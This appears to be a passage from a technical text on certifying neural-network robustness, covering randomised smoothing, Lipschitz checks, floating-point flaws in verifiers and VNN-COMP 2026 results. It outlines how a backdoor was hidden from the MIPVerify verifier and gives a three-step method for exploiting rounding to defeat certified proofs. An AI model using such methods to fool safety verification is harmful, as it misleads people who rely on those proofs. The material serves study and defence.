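Randomised smoothing produces a classifier with a known constant from any existing one. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the two most frequent classes, and let Φ^−1 be the function that converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. *Lipschitz Thinking* explains that Φ^−1 of each class's probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in L_2, whatever the original network does. The difference between two classes therefore has a constant of at most 2/σ, and the usual certificate gives the radius

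(σ/2)·(Φ^−1(p_A) − Φ^−1(p_B))

At (0, 0), with noise of σ = 0.25, the two-ReLU network classifies about 2.5% of noisy inputs as B. The smoothed classifier then has a guaranteed radius of about 0.49.

In practice one can only estimate these probabilities. If the network classifies 9,754 of 10,000 noisy copies as A, using a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence reduces the radius to about 0.47. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Hu and colleagues estimate that each image requires thousands to tens of thousands of network runs, and note that most evaluations therefore use at most 1,000 images.

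### Compared with complete verification

The three approaches give different kinds of answer for different amounts of work:

| | Lipschitz certificate | Randomised smoothing | Complete verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | proof or no answer | probabilistic guarantee or no answer | proof, adversarial example or timeout |
| Work per image | one network run, given a global constant | thousands of runs or more | from under a second to hours |
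| Suitable networks | built or trained for a small constant | any classifier, but only its smoothed version gets the guarantee | small ones, or larger ones that are easy to bound |
| Usual norm for images | L_2 | L_2 | L_∞ |

Murray reports certifying inputs to fully connected networks in milliseconds each, and certifying an entire test set of 500,000 examples. Complete verification left some of Kaulen's images undecided even after 1,000 seconds each. A Lipschitz check never times out, but it can fail to decide an image that a solver would decide.

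Certified accuracies from the two fields are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an L_2 radius of 36/255, while Kaulen's standard network has 66.0% at an L_∞ radius of 2/255. The networks also differ in size and training data. The closest comparison uses the 55.8% that Hu and colleagues certified at an L_2 radius of 108/255. That ball contains the L_∞ ball of radius 1.95/255, so 55.8% is also a lower bound on the network's robustness there, ten points below Kaulen's figure. But the bound counts only images whose entire L_2 ball is safe, a much stronger requirement, so the network's true robustness in L_∞ could be considerably higher.

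## What a proof of local robustness covers

An UNSAT verdict proves that one formula has no solution. The deployed classifier is safe only if it computes what the formula describes, the solver is correct, the inputs it receives have been checked, and the norm ball contains the input changes that matter.

### Real numbers and floating point

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but deployed networks compute in floating point, which rounds every result to a limited number of digits. Near 10^8, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 0.5 to 10^8 gives 10^8.

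Rounding of this kind can invalidate a correct proof. Suppose the two-ReLU network computes class A's score as

0.5 + ((0.5 + 10^8) − 10^8)

In real arithmetic, class A still scores 1 and the robustness radius is still 0.5, so a verifier returns UNSAT at ε = 0.4. In 32-bit arithmetic, the outer bracket evaluates to 0, so class A scores only 0.5. At (0.3, 0), class B scores 0.6, so the deployed network outputs B. Class A scores 1 again in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if the machine subtracts the two large numbers first.

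In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited this loss of digits to hide a backdoor from MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) extends the method to networks that detect the arithmetic they run on. It starts from a small digit classifier trained to resist L_∞ changes of up to 0.1. One altered version classifies 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and another does the reverse. The experiments also varied the batch size, software library and processor type, all of which can change the order in which a machine adds numbers. State-of-the-art verifiers did not cover all the ways these networks could run.

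An attacker does not need to tamper with the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, refuted MIPVerify's proofs about ordinary trained networks in three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the ball with the smallest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Change small patches of that point at random, by at most 2 × 10^−7 per value, and keep the changes that lower the margin.

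They tried this on 64 images with five implementations of convolution and found an adversarial example in 82 of the 320 cases. They found one in 32 of the 64 cases with Winograd convolution, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, and in 50 of the 256 cases with the other four implementations. In 18 cases, the point from the second step was already misclassified.

CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection against false proofs. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, while MIPVerify reported proofs for all of them. Jia and Rinard then built a network that CROWN also wrongly certifies. One of the network's scores is a ReLU that, in real arithmetic, stays just inactive throughout the ball, and the other is fixed at 10^−7. Rounding raised the first score above the second in all five implementations.

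### Ways to account for rounding

Jia and Rinard reject the fix of proving robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because the effect of rounding has no fixed size. In the altered two-ReLU network, rounding reduces the radius from 0.5 to 0.25.

They discuss three sounder options, each with a drawback. A solver could compute with exact fractions, but its proofs would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. They knew of no deep-learning library that offers this. A verifier could round every bound outwards to cover the network's rounding errors too, but the proof would then depend on how the network adds and multiplies, so switching to Winograd convolution or lower-precision hardware could invalidate it. Quantised networks avoid the mismatch if the formula reproduces their integer arithmetic, but researchers have studied their training and verification less.

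Developers may also compress a network after verifying it. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a method that proves a classification for every set of weights within a given range. They tested it on a digit classifier, varying the weights of one layer at a time. For one layer, with changes of up to 0.2% of its weight range, which corresponds to rounding to 8 bits, the method proved 69 of 100 images safe, compared with 13 for an earlier method. It covers the rounding of the weights but not yet the fixed-point arithmetic that a compressed network would use.

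Rounding can make Lipschitz certificates false, even though their bounds are usually loose. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions. On three image classifiers, a search found inputs with false certificates, but only at L_2 radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the radii the models were meant for, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search among 8-bit images found none.

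An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added 10^6 to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled the addition in the output layer. This left the Lipschitz constants unchanged and reduced accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but it magnified the rounding errors about a millionfold. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and 24 of those certificates were demonstrably false. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on images of clothing and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates.

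A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray instead adds a separate allowance to the usual check. In outline, the condition becomes

m(x) > L·ε + D

where D bounds the effect of rounding on the margin anywhere in the ball. In the altered two-ReLU network, a single addition near 10^8 can be wrong by up to 4. D is then larger than the margin of 1, and the check certifies nothing.

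On the real classifiers, the new check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, and measurements in higher precision before deployment recovered most of that loss. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but the Python certifier used in the experiments is not verified.

### What counts as a counterexample

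Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is valid. The VNN-COMP 2026 rule described earlier allows an error of up to 10^−4 in the output but none in the input. Suppose a tool checks the original two-ReLU network at ε = 0.49999 and returns (0.49999, 0). The margin there is 0.00002, so the property holds, but the tool still earns full points.

Ladner and colleagues ignore the outputs tools report and rely on their own reference run. This makes the decision reproducible, but they acknowledge that the reference run also rounds its results. In the altered network at ε = 0.4, (0.3, 0) would count as a counterexample under a 32-bit run that added the numbers in the order shown. Every tool that had correctly proved the property for real numbers would then lose 150 points.

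### Wrong answers in 2026

A verifier can also be wrong because of an ordinary programming error. The main track's penalty count combines wrong answers with missing counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues do not separate the two. Agate's 955 penalties, partly the result of a bug in writing out counterexamples, show how much that matters. The other penalties were distributed as follows:

| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks |
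|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP text classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), malware (2), two others (1 each) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | learned distribution shifts (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

vibecheck, PyRAT and three other tools received none. NeuralSAT's total therefore does not mean that it issued 94 false proofs. On safeNLP it found 573 valid counterexamples and received 86 penalties, which together come to 659, just below the 662 properties that α,β-CROWN refuted. The penalties may therefore all concern properties that are false, but NeuralSAT could have earned them either by claiming proofs or by submitting invalid counterexamples.

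The penalties reduced NeuralSAT's score to zero on both benchmarks. Without them, its total would have been about 1,866, enough to overtake PyRAT for third place.

A low count of false proofs is also weaker evidence of soundness than it appears, because a false proof is penalized only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. Benchmarks such as SoundnessBench catch some of these errors, but they cannot confirm that the proof for a particular image is correct.

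### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can write out a certificate for its UNSAT verdicts, and a much simpler program can then check each step. Users have to trust that program, but not the verifier's search, heuristics or GPU code.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) described such a method for simplex-based verifiers in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. It relies on Farkas's lemma, which says that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them with non-negative multipliers gives an obvious contradiction. The verifier records its tree of ReLU splits, with suitable multipliers for each leaf. For the original two-ReLU network at ε = 0.4, the certificate needs three leaves:

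| Leaf | An adversarial example needs | Bounds to add up | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| both active | 2·x1 ≥ 1 | 2 times (x1 ≤ 0.4) | 1 ≤ 0.8 |
| only the first active | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | (x1 ≤ 0.4) and (x2 ≤ 0.4) | 1 ≤ 0.8 |
| first inactive | h2 ≥ 1 | h2 ≤ 0.8 | 1 ≤ 0.8 |

The last leaf also needs a short proof that h2 ≤ 0.8, which follows from x1 − x2 ≤ 0.8. The checker confirms that the leaves cover every case and that the sums are right. It doesn't have to choose which ReLU to split or search for multipliers, so its code can be short and it can use exact fractions without becoming too slow.

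Isac and colleagues added the method to Marabou and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. They report that it produced proofs in almost all cases with little overhead. The overhead is small because most of the information needed for a proof already exists when simplex closes a branch.

Large searches are harder to certify because the certificate grows with the number of leaves. On the CIFAR-10 network discussed earlier, β-CROWN explored an average of 509,609 branches per query, and a certificate would need a record for each closed branch. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2026) proposes a format that different verifiers can share. The verifier outputs its tree of activation patterns, and the checker must then prove that each leaf contains no adversarial example. This moves work from the verifier to the checker, so checking takes longer.

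Ladner and colleagues describe requiring UNSAT proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would expose solver errors, but a proof in real arithmetic would not reveal the rounding failures described above. For example, a checker would accept the proof for the altered two-ReLU network because it is correct in real arithmetic.

### One ball around one input

A proof of local robustness at one image doesn't cover images outside its ball. Certified accuracy is measured on a set of test images, and applying it to new ones takes a statistical argument. Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test images at a radius of 2/255. If new images come from the same source and nobody tuned the network on the test images, the long-run share is likely between about 65.1% and 67.0%. Le and Cao used only 100 test images in their experiments, so the uncertainty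 for each network can be around ten percentage points either way.

Even from a precise average, a user cannot tell whether the next image is one of the certified ones. The system has to verify that image when it arrives, which can take milliseconds with a Lipschitz check but may take minutes with a complete verifier. The correct label is also unknown then, so the proof shows only that the network's answer, right or wrong, is constant throughout the ball.

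For networks too large to verify exactly, Tumlin and colleagues offer a probabilistic alternative based on conformal inference, a statistical method that uses samples to bound how often a prediction fails. The amount of computation depends on how long the network takes to run, not on its internal structure. However, the guarantee applies to inputs drawn at random, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. In the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.51, about 99% of the square is safe, so a guarantee covering 95% of it could be correct even though adversarial examples exist.

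### Whether the norm ball is the right region

Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few real attackers have to keep their changes imperceptibly small. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. An attacker who can choose the image can also look for one that the network already gets wrong. Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network for radius 8/255 misclassifies 42.81% of unaltered test images, so such an image would be easy to find. Robust training can help this attacker when it lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

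The ball can also be too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed images within the certified radius until people gave them a different label. The networks provably kept their original answers, which were now wrong. Suppose the true class in the two-ReLU example changes from A to B at x1 = 0.35. The proof at ε = 0.4 then guarantees that the network misclassifies (0.38, 0).

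This problem grows with the radius. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the L_∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any purely black-and-white digit contains the same uniformly grey image. No classifier can or should be robust at that radius for two different digits. At radius 8/255 on colour photographs, the true class probably changes much less often, but the definition of the ball does not rule it out.

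The main argument for the norm ball is that it makes robustness claims precise enough to test. "Robust to changes of up to 8/255 in L_∞" is either true or false for a given network and image, and a single counterexample refutes it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could show that published defences failed because the developers had stated the norm and the radius. If the developers had claimed robustness to "realistic attacks", they could have disputed whether each counterexample was realistic. Many stronger attackers can also make small changes, so a network that fails in a small ball will usually fail against them too.

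Proving robustness within a norm ball is a useful test, but passing it is weak evidence of security because the proof does not rule out attacks that rotate, cover or replace the object being classified.

### Verifying other kinds of change

Verifiers can also check regions other than norm balls if constraints or another network can describe them. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP, for example, covers camera movement. It uses a dense three-dimensional scan of a room to compute the range of values each pixel takes as the camera moves or turns slightly. The verifier then checks the box formed by these ranges.

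α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six. The movements are tiny, however: the examples that Ladner and colleagues give are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. The box is also much larger than the set of real views. The camera moves along a single line, while the box lets all 5,376 pixel values vary independently. A proof for the box covers the movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position could produce.

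In a second benchmark, a generative network takes a handwritten digit and a few numbers that control how far the image is slanted, and passes the altered image to a classifier. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks a ball in the space of control numbers instead of pixels. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 queries, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. Such a ball can contain large, natural-looking pixel changes that a small L_∞ ball would miss. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a real slanted digit.

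For text, the safeNLP benchmark described earlier draws its boxes around sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model produces from a sentence and its variants. One task reflects a European rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. The benchmark's designers suggest using the verified classifier as a filter in front of a larger system. As with the slanted digits, the value of the proof depends on the quality of the sample of variants used to define the region.

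Some attacks are easier to describe exactly. Tumlin and colleagues include a benchmark for malware detectors in which the attacker may append harmless bytes to a file or alter sections that never run. These edits leave the program working, so they match a real attacker's aims more closely than a small change to every input value. The benchmark represents the edits as ranges of the detector's input features, and a proof covers the attack only if those ranges include every edit the attacker can make.
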